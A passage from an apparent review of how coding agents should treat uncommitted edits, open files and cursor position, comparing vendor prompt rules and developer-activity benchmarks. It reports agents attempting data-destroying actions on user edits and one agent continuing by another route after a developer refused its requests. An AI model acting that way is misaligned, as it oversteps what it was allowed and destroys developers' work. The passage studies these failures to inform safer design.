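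The exact measure requires computing how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical beyond grid worlds. It also gives all states equal weight, so losing four hours of work could count the same as losing a particular arrangement of blank lines. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is bad, and that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent halfway through converting a database might do more damage by stopping.

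### Learned estimates of reversibility

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) estimates reversibility from experience by training a model to predict which of two events in a recorded run came first. If the events occur in either order, the model can't predict the order, and the agent can probably get from each to the other. If one always comes first, as an intact vase comes before a broken one, the change between them is probably irreversible. Nobody has to label the data, because the recording already contains the order.

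An agent can use the estimate to avoid irreversible actions. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility classifier to decide when a learning agent should call for human help. But the estimate describes what happened in the recorded runs, which may differ from what is possible. If no agent in those runs restored a deleted file from Git, deletion would look permanent. The method also compares events only within a limited time window, and *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that this hides slower recoveries. The same paper criticizes using one cutoff for all actions, which has to be reset for each new environment.

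Both methods could help an agent estimate *w*. Neither shows what the developer wants.

### Why an undo is not permission

A working undo reduces the harm from a wrong action (*w* in the threshold rule), but it doesn't change the probability that the developer wants the action (*p*).

The rule can hide this difference. When a wrong action does less harm than a question, the threshold falls below zero, and the rule favors acting over asking however unlikely the developer is to want the change. Including the option of doing nothing removes many of these cases, because an edit the developer probably doesn't want has little expected benefit, but it doesn't remove them all. Suppose the developer has told the agent to leave `payments.py` alone, and the agent is 90% sure that a small, easily reversed edit there would help. The rule still favors the edit, despite the developer's instruction.

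Permission is simpler to treat as a separate condition than as part of the expected loss. The agent works out which actions the request and the developer's instructions allow, and uses expected loss only to choose among those. A defender of the rule could count overriding the developer as part of the loss, but no backup reduces that part, so the agent would still need to know what the developer allows. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also keep authorization separate and don't treat reversibility as a replacement for it.

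Technical permissions also aren't enough to decide whether an agent should act or ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents can stay within their permission settings and still exceed the scope of the task. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued by another route.

The agent also needs a separate probability for each action. The 80% applies only to which test the developer means, so the agent can't use it to justify discarding the edits in `auth.py` to start from a clean copy.

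### Costs that remain after an undo

Undoing a change takes attention, because the developer has to notice it, work out what the agent did, reverse it and return to their own work. If a guess has an 80% chance of being right, acting on it takes less time on average than asking only if undoing it takes less than 10 minutes, which is easy to exceed when the agent has changed a dozen files. The agent can make undoing faster by keeping its edits small and listing them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the time already spent as lost, because no rollback can recover it.

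Damage may also go unnoticed until recovery is impossible. Suppose a developer loses 5 minutes to a wrong edit if they catch it promptly, but one in ten goes unnoticed until the old version is gone, and they then lose 240 minutes. The expected loss is 28.5 minutes and the threshold is about 93%, nearly the same as for the unreliable backup. Reporting each change and keeping copies for longer both reduce this risk.

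Later edits can complicate an undo even when the saved copy survives. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file from a snapshot brought back the original text but erased edits that someone had made after the agent's. Merging the versions preserved later edits in separate paragraphs, but the tool did not merge edits that overlapped. Waghmare and Sufi also call a restoration exact only if nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. If an agent publishes a password, for example, deleting the post doesn't make the password secret again.

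### The cost of constant questions

These objections all favor asking more often, but asking often can make each question less useful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews research finding that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

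*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. An agent that treats them as evidence of what the developer wants could become more confident just as the developer stops reading what they approve.

Waghmare and Sufi found that asking only about actions that are hard to undo led to no fewer approval requests than a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. They replayed 1,209 harmless runs from two general benchmarks of tool-using agents. Their reversibility-based gate would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. The result may differ for coding, where many writes are edits to files with a saved version.

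An agent may help more by asking better questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that approval prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the steps for undoing an action and lets the user inspect them before approving the action.

An agent can also avoid some questions by creating its own undo. Suppose it is 80% sure of its guess, and copying the files at risk takes half a minute and reduces the time lost to a wrong action from 240 minutes to 5. The average time lost by copying and then acting is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes for a question. The agent has to confirm that the copy is complete before it acts, and the developer must still have allowed the action.

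## What makers instruct coding agents to do with workspace state

A coding agent's maker has usually settled some questions about workspace state in the system prompt, such as whether to ask about an unfamiliar edit or how much weight to give an open file. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the harness places before the developer's request.

Some of these instructions respond to known failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a rollout. OpenAI changed how it trained the model and added text to the Codex CLI prompt so that the model would resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. A rule like this is good evidence that the maker has seen or expects a problem, but agents have deleted data despite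 written rules against it, so the rule is poor evidence of how the model behaves.

### Which instructions are public

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, and OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, an undated page written for GPT-5.3-Codex, reprints a full starter prompt. VS Code (2025) announced in June that anyone could read the code of Copilot Chat, Microsoft's coding assistant, including its prompts and the context it sends to models. Willison (2025) soon traced the agent's main instructions to a single source file, which contains a program that composes the prompt. According to *VSCode-Copilot的系统提示词* (2025), a Chinese-language post that reprints part of the file, the program first checks which tools the agent has, such as a terminal. Two developers using Copilot can therefore have agents with different instructions.

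Claude Code and Cursor, whose source code is closed, do not allow this kind of inspection.

OpenAI adapted the Codex starter prompt from the prompt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November 2025 model, and tuned it on internal tests for several qualities, including "bias for action". In its guide, OpenAI advises builders to increase the model's autonomy when they run such tests, but adds that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. The starter prompt may therefore discourage questions more than a developer at the keyboard would like.

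### Open files and selected text

Microsoft treats the file a developer has open differently from the text they have selected. As of 2026, VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* describes the defaults for the editor's Local harness. In Ask mode, which answers questions, the harness includes the active editor's context with the request. In Agent mode, it includes selected text but only suggests the active file as an attachment. Microsoft will remove the Local harness in February 2027. Its replacement, the Copilot harness, can receive the active editor's context automatically, but a separate Agents window leaves it out unless the developer changes the setting.

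In the running example, Agent mode would suggest attaching `payments.py` to "fix the failing test". The developer knows whether the tab is left over from yesterday and can decide whether to attach it. If they had highlighted a line of the rounding test, that line would go to the model automatically. The difference makes sense because people select text on purpose more often than they leave a file open on purpose, although they may have selected it only to copy it. VS Code advises developers to attach an important file themselves and not to assume that the model receives all the text of an open file.

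One Copilot Chat prompt template, used for suggesting code edits, gives editor state more weight. In it, Microsoft describes the cursor position as potentially crucial for understanding which code the developer is focused on. This is reasonable for a tool that proposes an edit near the cursor, but a developer typing a request into a chat panel may have left the cursor anywhere.

Cline's 2025 prompt was the most explicit about the relevance of workspace state. Cline added the visible files and open tabs to each message, and the prompt described them as potentially relevant information that the user had not written. The model could use this information but was not to assume the user was referring to it unless the message made that clear. OpenAI's starter prompt for Codex gives no guidance on editor state, although Codex CLI can attach it, so the model has to judge how much an open tab matters.

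### Edits the agent did not make

In its starter prompt, OpenAI tells the model that it may be in a "dirty git worktree", meaning one with uncommitted changes. The model must never revert changes it did not make unless the user explicitly asks. It should carefully read and work with changes in files it has recently touched, and ignore changes in unrelated files.

OpenAI's reason is that the user made these changes. An agent can't confirm this from Git, but it is the safer assumption, because keeping a formatter's output by mistake does much less harm than discarding an hour of the developer's work.

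OpenAI's rules vary more on changes that appear while the agent is working. Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)* is an anonymous, undated comparison of two other Codex prompts. The older prompt is consistent with how the February 2026 system card says Codex should handle conflicts, and the newer one opens with the same words as a prompt circulating for GPT-5.5. Both are unofficial copies, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's wording than its own guide.

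| Prompt | Unexpected change unrelated to the task | Unexpected change that affects the task |
|---|---|---|
| Starter prompt from OpenAI | Stop immediately and ask | Stop immediately and ask |
| Older prompt copied on Diffchecker | Carry on | Stop and ask if it directly conflicts |
| Newer prompt copied on Diffchecker | Ignore it | Work with it, and ask only if it makes the task impossible |

If the developer saves `payments.py` while the agent is repairing the login code, the agent has to stop under the starter prompt but carries on under either of the others. If the developer instead changes the timeout in `auth.py` from 30 seconds to 60 while the agent is writing a fix that depends on 30, the older Diffchecker prompt requires the agent to ask a question. Under the newer one, the agent would adapt its fix to 60 seconds, which avoids an interruption but assumes the developer has finished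 changing the number.

All of these prompts forbid the agent to revert the change. They disagree about when it is worth interrupting the developer.

Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, a third-party copy of a file from a test version of Codex CLI (0.148.0-alpha.5), still contains the strictest rule, the instruction to stop immediately. The file is for an older model, so its presence does not show that newer models receive the rule.

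The starter prompt is also hard to follow consistently. It forbids the model to end its turn with a request for clarification unless "truly blocked", yet requires it to stop at any unexpected change. The specific rule presumably overrides the general one, but the model has to infer this. The model also has to know which changes are its own, and `git status` doesn't show who made them. Gemini CLI's 2025 prompt required the same knowledge, since it let the model revert changes without being asked only if they were its own and had caused an error.

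A separate copy of the project avoids some of these collisions. OpenAI's later guides suggest that the agent create isolated worktrees, which are extra working trees attached to the same repository, so that it can edit files without changing the developer's copies. But Git builds a new worktree from a commit, so the worktree lacks the uncommitted edits in `auth.py` and the untracked `seed.sql`. The agent may then repair an outdated version of the login code.

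### Unfamiliar files and unrelated failures

Short requests can lead to large deletions. OpenAI's examples are "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". It says an agent might respond with commands such as `git clean -xfd`, which deletes untracked and ignored files, or `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to tracked files.

The starter prompt forbids destructive commands "like" `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user specifically requests or approves them. Both commands could erase the edits in `auth.py`, but neither would normally delete the untracked `seed.sql`. The model has to infer that the rule also covers `git clean` and `rm`. The newer prompt on Diffchecker also tells the model to ask for approval if the request is ambiguous. That covers "reset the branch", which could mean discarding everything or only moving back one commit and keeping the edits.

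An early Codex prompt from 2025 told the model to check `git status` at the end of a task and revert any scratch files. The rule is sensible, and OpenAI presumably meant files that the agent had made for its own use. But an agent that kept no record of those files could mistake `seed.sql` for one of them and remove it.

In its 2026 prompting guidance for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests telling the model not to get around obstacles by taking destructive shortcuts, such as discarding unfamiliar files that may be work in progress.

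The technical limits on Codex would not protect `seed.sql` either. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex in its `Auto` setting can edit files and run commands in the working directory without approval. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. These limits depend on where a file is, and `seed.sql` is inside the project, so the written rule may be the only safeguard for a file that has no other copy. Codex always requires approval for calls to connected apps and outside tools that are labeled destructive, but this protection depends on the tool's maker labeling it correctly.

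The early Codex prompt told the model to ignore unrelated bugs and broken tests, and not to fix existing errors that a project's automatic checks reported on lines it hadn't touched. These instructions keep the agent from turning a small request into a general repair. They don't help when a developer says "fix the failing test" and two tests fail, because the agent would first have to know which failure is unrelated.

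Newer instructions focus on the scope of the change. The newer Diffchecker prompt limits edits to the modules and behavior that the request and surrounding code imply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, an undated guide for companies that build on the model, suggests running the tests appropriate to a change and running broader tests only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. An agent that had chosen the login test could follow both by fixing it, reporting that the rounding test still fails and leaving `payments.py` alone.

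### Existing code and instruction files

Makers instruct agents to rely heavily on existing code when deciding how to carry out a task. Under the Codex starter prompt, the model should follow the project's patterns, naming and formatting, and explain any departure from them. It may introduce non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters, only if there is a clear reason and the file already contains such characters.

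These rules cover how to make a change, but existing code is less useful for deciding how much to change. The starter prompt also instructs the model to cover "all relevant surfaces" so that behavior stays consistent across the application. For a login timeout, this could mean editing the web page, the mobile interface and the documentation as well as `auth.py`. The newer Diffchecker prompt is more restrictive and instructs the model to avoid unrelated restructuring unless finishing safely requires it.

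A project can also contain instructions addressed to the agent. Codex CLI looks for files named `AGENTS.md` in the user's Codex settings folder and in each folder from the top of the repository down to the current one. Files in deeper folders override those above them. According to OpenAI, Codex CLI passes each file to the model as a user-role message before the actual request. These files therefore have much the same standing as the developer's own words, even if a colleague wrote them months ago for another purpose.

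OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instruction files than earlier models, and strongly recommends that builders check them. An unclear or conflicting instruction in a skill file (reusable guidance for one kind of task) may make the model pause early. OpenAI suggests stating that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. Rombaut cites a 2026 study by Galster and colleagues of 2,926 GitHub repositories, which found that developers' ways of configuring coding agents remain fragmented, so an agent can't assume that a missing `AGENTS.md` means the developer has no preferences.

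### Whether silence permits an action

*System prompt of GitHub Copilot Agent Mode*, an unofficial copy, requires the model to follow the user's requirements "carefully & to the letter". OpenAI's starter prompt gives the model more discretion. If details are missing, the model should make reasonable assumptions and deliver working code.

The companies' general rules for their models lie between these. Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, says they should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and pay attention to unstated standards. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says the model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Both would discourage "fixing" a failing test by deleting it or rewriting the payments code because a tab was open, but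 neither can determine which of two tests the developer meant.

Both documents also call for care with side effects and hard-to-reverse actions. Anthropic's constitution notes that waiting for a person can take a lot of time, and encourages the model to keep working and make its choices reversible. It also says that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action, which agrees with the threshold rule.

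In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, OpenAI says its flagship model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the model can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits for a reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions.

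This is a seller's description of its own product, and it does not define "routine" or "consequential". On a plausible reading, an agent in the running example would run both tests, ask which one the developer meant and investigate while it waited. If the developer did not answer, it might begin a small repair to the login code, but it would not discard the edits in `auth.py`.

OpenAI acknowledges that the model may stop to ask when a user expects it to continue, and offers builders prompts to reduce this. Under one of these prompts, the model needs no permission for reversible tasks, fixes, or anything the task strongly implies, and should not add warnings or approval steps because of "hypothetical risk". Read literally, this lets the model make any reversible change that the developer has not forbidden, including one that nobody asked for. The same prompt also instructs the model to finish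 the authorized work before seeking approval, so that the user approves a concrete result. This rule is more useful, because a developer can judge a finished edit more easily than a description of one.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, also undated, covers a newer model and comes closer to treating permission as a separate condition. Its suggested prompts instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions within the scope of the task and to state them. They also instruct it to check that it is authorized to take its next steps, and to stop before irreversible or destructive actions.

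Another, looser prompt in the same guide has the model proceed on its own, including when it resolves merge conflicts, unless an action is "clearly" destructive or irreversible. A merge conflict arises when two branches have changed the same lines and Git can't combine them. An ordinary edit to resolve one can discard a colleague's work without any command that looks destructive.

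## What records of working developers show about open files, cursor position and recent edits

VS Code's Agent mode gives selected text more weight than an open file, and researchers can test choices like this by recording developers at work. In some studies, a model uses only a developer's activity to predict what they want. In others, the model also gets a real typed request, and the researchers test whether editor state improves its answer. A coding agent normally has a request, so a signal that helps a lot without one may add less in practice.

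### Editor logs before language models

Before language models could write useful code, researchers tried to infer a programmer's task from editor activity. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites early studies that predicted intent from logs of editor commands and others that inferred upcoming tasks from the code a developer visited.

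Kersten and Murphy tested the well-known degree-of-interest model in *Using Task Context to Improve Programmer Productivity* (2006). Their tool, Mylar, scored files and functions in the Eclipse editor. An item's score rose when the programmer selected or edited it and decayed as the programmer did other things, and Mylar hid items with low scores. The decay depended on later activity rather than elapsed time, so a weekend away left the scores unchanged.

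Suppose selecting a file adds 1 point to its score, editing it adds 2, and each later event in another file subtracts 0.1. A file selected once drops to zero after ten events in other files. A file with 10 selections and 15 edits starts at 40 points and still has 30 after a hundred events in other files. Both files may still be open, so a list of open files would not distinguish them.

In the field study, 16 industry programmers used Mylar for their daily work after a period with ordinary Eclipse. Kersten and Murphy compared each programmer's edit ratio (edits relative to selections) across the two periods, because someone who finds the right code sooner should spend less effort looking around. The ratio improved by a statistically significant amount with Mylar, which suggests that recent selections and edits are a good guide to which code a programmer will need next. The result is weaker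 evidence that activity reveals the task, because the programmers told Mylar which task they were starting. In the running example, the developer may have moved from the login work to the rounding work without telling anyone, a kind of switch Mylar did not have to detect.

Programmers also use the editor's state to remind themselves what they were doing. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), Parnin and Rugaber examined 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and surveyed 414 programmers. In most sessions, the programmer looked at other places in the code before making the first edit, so the files on screen just after a break may only show someone finding their place again. Some programmers leave a deliberate compile error where they stop, so that the next build leads them back to it. An agent that finds such an error has good evidence of where the developer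 was working, but repairing it unasked would remove the reminder.

### How ProCodeBench records developers

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, tested whether current models can infer a task from editor activity. They paid 1,246 experienced industry developers to work for three consecutive days, each on a project they were already maintaining, with a VS Code extension that logged their actions. The extension collected about 4.63 million events.

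The extension logged edits, copying and pasting, switches between views, cursor movements and selections, terminal commands, debugging output, accepted code completions and requests to coding agents. Each record had a time and some content, such as the inserted and deleted text with the surrounding code for an edit, or the command, its exit code and its output for a terminal command.

Cursor movements and selections made up about 40% of the events and view switches about 13%, and both were more common than edits. Much of what an editor can record therefore comes from reading. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which also analyzes code editor logs, warns that such data is complex and noisy. It estimates context switching by counting how often a developer returns to the editor window, though the developer may have left only to read documentation for the same task.

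Li and colleagues turned the logs into a benchmark called ProCodeBench. The developers hadn't written down what they were trying to do, so the researchers had to add this afterward.

1. A language model read windows of 50 consecutive events, marked where each intent began and ended, and described it in words.
2. A filter kept the segments that contained substantial edits or an explicit request to an AI assistant. A language model then checked that each segment was coherent and matched its description.
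3. Two experts corrected the descriptions and restored good segments that the filter had wrongly discarded.

This produced 5,492 examples. The researchers kept the most recent 774 for testing, although their published scores cover 759. A model receives the trace that precedes an intent, describes the intent, and scores a point if another language model judges its description equivalent to the reference description. The developers did not supply the reference descriptions, although Li and colleagues call them the developers' real intents. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be right, and a model may get credit for agreeing with another model's mistake.

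### The retry decorator

One example from ProCodeBench comes from a Python project that fetches data from outside services. The developer:

1. copies a note about handling failed API calls by retrying them, which also says to review the files in two folders
2. opens `dataflows/utils.py`
3. adds two imports there and defines `retry_with_backoff`, a decorator, which is a wrapper that changes how a function behaves without editing its body
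4. opens `dataflows/alpha_vantage_common.py`, which contains functions that call an API
5. adds the line `import time` to that file
6. goes back to `utils.py` to look at the decorator
7. returns to `alpha_vantage_common.py`

The expected answer is that the developer wants to apply the new decorator to the API-calling functions across the data modules. The copied note gives the purpose, the edit in `utils.py` gives the method, and the move to the second file suggests where to use it. No single event would be enough to infer this. Opening `alpha_vantage_common.py` is informative mainly because the developer has just written a retry decorator and has not yet used it.

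A snapshot taken at the end would contain less. It might list `alpha_vantage_common.py` as the active file and show an unused import in it. If the developer had saved the file, an agent that ran `git diff` would also find the unused decorator and could probably work out the rest. The agent would not see the copied note, which is almost a written instruction and makes this example easier than most.

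The example is less clear about how many files the change should cover, even if an agent guesses the next step correctly. The note names two folders, while the expected answer covers only the data modules. The extra `import time` doesn't quite fit either, since a file can use the decorator without it. The developer may also have planned to add a pause between calls.

### Scores and errors

Given only the trace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the seven language models at 13.57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 11.46%. With five attempts per example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got at least one right 24.37% of the time. Li and colleagues then gave four of the models access to the project's code, either through a search system that picked out relevant code or through an agent that could browse and search the files.

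| Model | Trace only | With the best search system | With the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.59% | 14.36% | 35.57% |
| GLM-5 | 7.77% | 11.07% | 16.73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.77% | 11.86% | 15.81% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.43% | 11.59% | 15.02% |

Reading the code helped every model, and it helped GPT-5.4 a great deal. Activity seems hard to interpret without knowing what the code does, which favors agents that can read the code themselves. But the agents needed an average of 23 tool calls per prediction, and the best one was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. Newer models may do better. A typed request should also make prediction much easier, because a request like "fix the failing test" rules out most of what a developer might be doing.

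Li and colleagues show the sort of activity that makes prediction difficult, though they do not sort the wrong predictions by kind. In one trace, a developer fixing a crash in a login function opens `auth.js`, sets a breakpoint and starts the program. They then open a settings file and the README, return to `auth.js`, look at a second code file, and come back again. They add a check for a missing value, undo it, and write a different check with a fallback. A snapshot taken at the wrong moment would show the README as the active file, and an agent that relied on the latest edit could propose the check that the developer had just rejected.

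When Li and colleagues had a language model generate an artificial trace to match each real developer's, the simulated developers went almost directly from opening a file to editing and testing it. Training on these artificial traces made small models worse at predicting real developers' intents. Qwen-3-8B's score fell from 2.53% to 1.97%, whereas training on real traces raised it to 5.84%. Tests that use simulated developers may therefore make editor state look more informative than it is.

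### Removing one signal at a time

Li and colleagues also retested three models after removing one kind of event at a time from the traces. The table shows the number of correct predictions out of 759, converted from their percentages.

| Events removed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 87 | 21 |
| Edits | 32 | 24 | 5 |
| Terminal commands | 90 | 75 | 18 |
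| View switches | 95 | 81 | 23 |
| Cursor movements and selections | 97 | 85 | 24 |
| Copying and pasting | 99 | 85 | 22 |
| Requests to coding agents | 101 | 86 | 20 |

Edits mattered far more than any other signal. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 71 of its 103 correct predictions. Removing terminal commands had the next largest effect, a loss of 13. The other losses are so small that a few different answers could change their order. MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better without cursor events or view switches. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models may treat such signals as noise, but the gain was only two or three examples, so it could also be chance.

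The test probably overstates the importance of edits. The filter favored segments with substantial edits, so tasks that are mostly reading were less likely to enter the benchmark. Each edit record also includes the file's path and some of its code, so removing edits removes that information too.

The test may also understate how useful the other signals are, because it measures only what each adds to the rest. If a developer opens `auth.py` and then edits it, the edit record already identifies the file, so removing the view switch has little effect. The branch name and the edits in the running example overlap in the same way. The test also combines cursor movements with selections, even though a developer moves the cursor constantly and selects text much less often. A different experiment would be needed to measure them separately.

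### Highlighted code and cursor position

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested selection and cursor position in *EDIT-Bench*, using real requests from developers. They built a VS Code extension in which a developer highlights some code, writes a short instruction and chooses between two models' answers. They collected 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users. After discarding near-duplicates, trivial requests and requests they could not test, they had 109 distinct problems, which they translated into several languages to make 540.

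Many of the requests depend on context. One user wrote "do not use R style, use python style", and others pasted an error message with no instruction. The median highlighted passage was 138 tokens long, in files of around 4,500 tokens, so a selection can direct a model to about 3% of a file.

Chi and colleagues tested seven models on the same problems with three different amounts of information. Each score is the percentage of problems for which the model's code passed every test.

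| Model | Code and request | With highlighted code | With highlighted code and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.41 | 64.81 | 64.26 |
| o3-mini | 60.00 | 56.30 | 55.19 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.48 | 53.89 | 53.89 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.63 | 56.48 | 58.15 |
| GLM-4.6 | 52.96 | 56.48 | 44.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.59 | 52.96 | 56.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.48 | 54.26 | 52.78 |
| Average | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

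Highlighted code helped five of the seven models, but the average gain was 0.7 percentage points, equivalent to less than one of the 109 distinct problems. Chi and colleagues nevertheless call it crucial. Adding the cursor position then helped two models, hurt four and left one unchanged. The average fell, mostly because GLM-4.6 lost more than 11 points. Without that model, the average would have barely changed.

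The prompt that included the highlight also told the model to change only the highlighted section, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the highlight either. That instruction could help a model that tends to edit too much, or hurt one when the right fix reaches beyond the selection. Chi and colleagues did not test the cursor on its own, so the results don't show whether it helps when nothing is selected, which is when an agent would need it most.

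In all three conditions, each model also received the file to be edited, which may explain why the highlight added so little. In a file of a few hundred lines, the request is often enough to find the right place. A selection could save much more work for an agent searching a project with thousands of files, but the benchmark doesn't measure that benefit.

One of the problems shows that a missing selection can also be evidence. The user's entire instruction was "remove", and the file contained a graph class with faulty functions for removing vertices and edges. Taken literally, the instruction could mean deleting the class or one of the functions. Chi and colleagues concluded that the user wanted working removal functions, because the user had highlighted nothing and the extension could only add code without a selection. A coding agent can delete code without a selection, so it would have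 much less reason to rule out deletion and should ask what the developer meant.

### How much edit history helps

Next-edit predictors propose a developer's next change while the developer works, without a typed request. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) describes what these tools collect, including recently viewed code, the code around the cursor and an edit history that keeps text the developer has since undone.

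*Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict the last edit in a commit from the earlier ones, using 210 commits from popular GitHub projects. Claude 4 Sonnet put its edit in the right place 80.00% of the time but matched the developer's text exactly only 46.67% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 63.81% and 17.14%. Exact matching rejects edits that do the same thing with different text, so it exaggerates the gap between predicting location and predicting content. Even so, recent edits appear to show where a developer will work next more reliably than what they will write there.

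These commits were easier to predict than ordinary work. Lu and colleagues chose them by hand and included only small additions close together in one file. They also assumed that developers edit from top to bottom, since a commit doesn't record the order of its edits. When they prepared training data under similar limits, a language model judged that the last edit followed logically from the earlier ones in only 81% of commits. In one of their counterexamples, a developer updates a version number and then changes an email address. If edits in the same commit can be unrelated, uncommitted edits built up over several days probably have less in common.

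*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a next-edit tool for developers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. To measure how much edit history is useful, the researchers gave one small trained model between one and nine of the developer's past edits and tested it in four programming languages.

| Past edits supplied, at most | Correct location when the developer moved elsewhere | Exact match with the developer's edit |
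|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 20.9% |
| 7 | 67.4% | 22.8% |
| 9 | 67.8% | 22.3% |

The model predicted the edit's location about as well from one previous edit as from three, but it wrote the edit best with three. With five or more, both scores were lower than with three. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to irrelevant history, which fits the idea behind Kersten and Murphy's decaying score. Chen and colleagues didn't test the model without any history, so their table shows how quickly edits become less useful but not how much the latest one helps. ProCodeBench is better evidence of that because it includes a test with the edits removed.

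The tool also has to recognize when recent edits don't call for another one. Chen and colleagues included cases where the developer stayed in the same place or stopped editing. Claude 4, without special training, correctly suggested no move in only 9.6% of these cases, while the small model did so in 89.4% after training on edit histories. Some of that training used sequences in which the next edit was unrelated to the earlier ones, to teach the model to make no suggestion. A coding agent may need similar restraint when it finds a half-finished pattern of edits, since the developer may have stopped on purpose.

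A recent edit can mislead in other ways. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) describes an edit that looks like the start of a renaming but only changes which existing item the code uses. An agent that carried out the renaming everywhere would break the rest of the program. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) warns the model, in its instructions for a prediction task, that a developer who deletes a passage may later restore it.

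A model can also mistake a recent change for an error. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) tests how often an edit predictor wrongly reverts what the user has just written. For a coding agent, this is the more serious mistake, because a recent edit is good evidence of what the developer wants to keep, even when its purpose is unclear.

### How often developers correct an agent's reading

None of these tests measures how often an assistant misunderstands its user in ordinary work. The best estimate comes from *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 sessions. The developers had saved their chat histories in public GitHub repositories with a tool called SpecStory. A language model sorted the messages into 20 categories. On a sample of 400 messages, its labels agreed fairly well with those of two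 researchers. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.80 out of 1.

One category, alignment correction, covers messages that redirect the assistant when its output runs but misses what the developer meant. These made up 7.21% of messages, or about 5,400, roughly one for every two sessions. The rate was 0.73% among opening messages, since there was usually nothing to correct yet, and 8.40% among later ones.

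A rate per message can overstate or understate how often misunderstandings occur, because a developer may send three messages to correct one mistake, or undo an edit without sending any. Tang and colleagues note that SpecStory does not reliably record whether a developer accepted, rejected or canceled a change. Their sample also leans toward personal projects, 67.3% of which had a single contributor, and excludes terminal agents such as Claude Code.

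The logs don't show why the assistant went wrong. In one correction, the developer asks why the assistant isn't following a preferences file, which suggests that the assistant ignored an instruction it had. Other messages that seem to correct the assistant may come from developers who have changed their minds. Tang and colleagues have a separate category for adjusting existing code, but 43% of the corrections also belong to it. They analyzed only what developers wrote, so they can't link a correction to an open file, a cursor position or an old edit.

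In the running example, suppose the agent repairs the login test and the developer replies, "no, the other one". The analysis would count the reply as a correction, but it would not show whether the agent had relied too heavily on the branch name or whether it had seen that `payments.py` was open. To find out, researchers would need to save the workspace state with each request and ask the developer what they had meant.

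The messages do show how much developers expect an assistant to work out. About a third were 50 characters or shorter, and 0.74% were brief commands such as "fix it" that relied entirely on earlier context. But developers evidently don't assume that the assistant can see everything, because in 8.46% of messages they supplied information themselves, including facts about the workspace. One developer explained that they had restarted VS Code, so a changed environment variable was now active.

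### A ranking of editor signals

No study compares all the editor signals on the same requests, so a ranking has to combine different experiments with some judgment.

| Rank | Signal | Closest measurement | Main weakness of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recent edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 71 of 103 correct predictions without them | No typed request, and the examples favored edits |
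| 2 | Selected text | Average gain of 0.7 points in EDIT-Bench | The prompt also restricted where the model could edit |
| 3 | Active file | Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 8 of 103 correct predictions without view switches | View switches cover every file the developer looked at |
| 4 | Cursor position | Average loss of 1.4 points when added to selected text | Chi and colleagues did not test it without a selection |
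| 5 | Other open files | None | |

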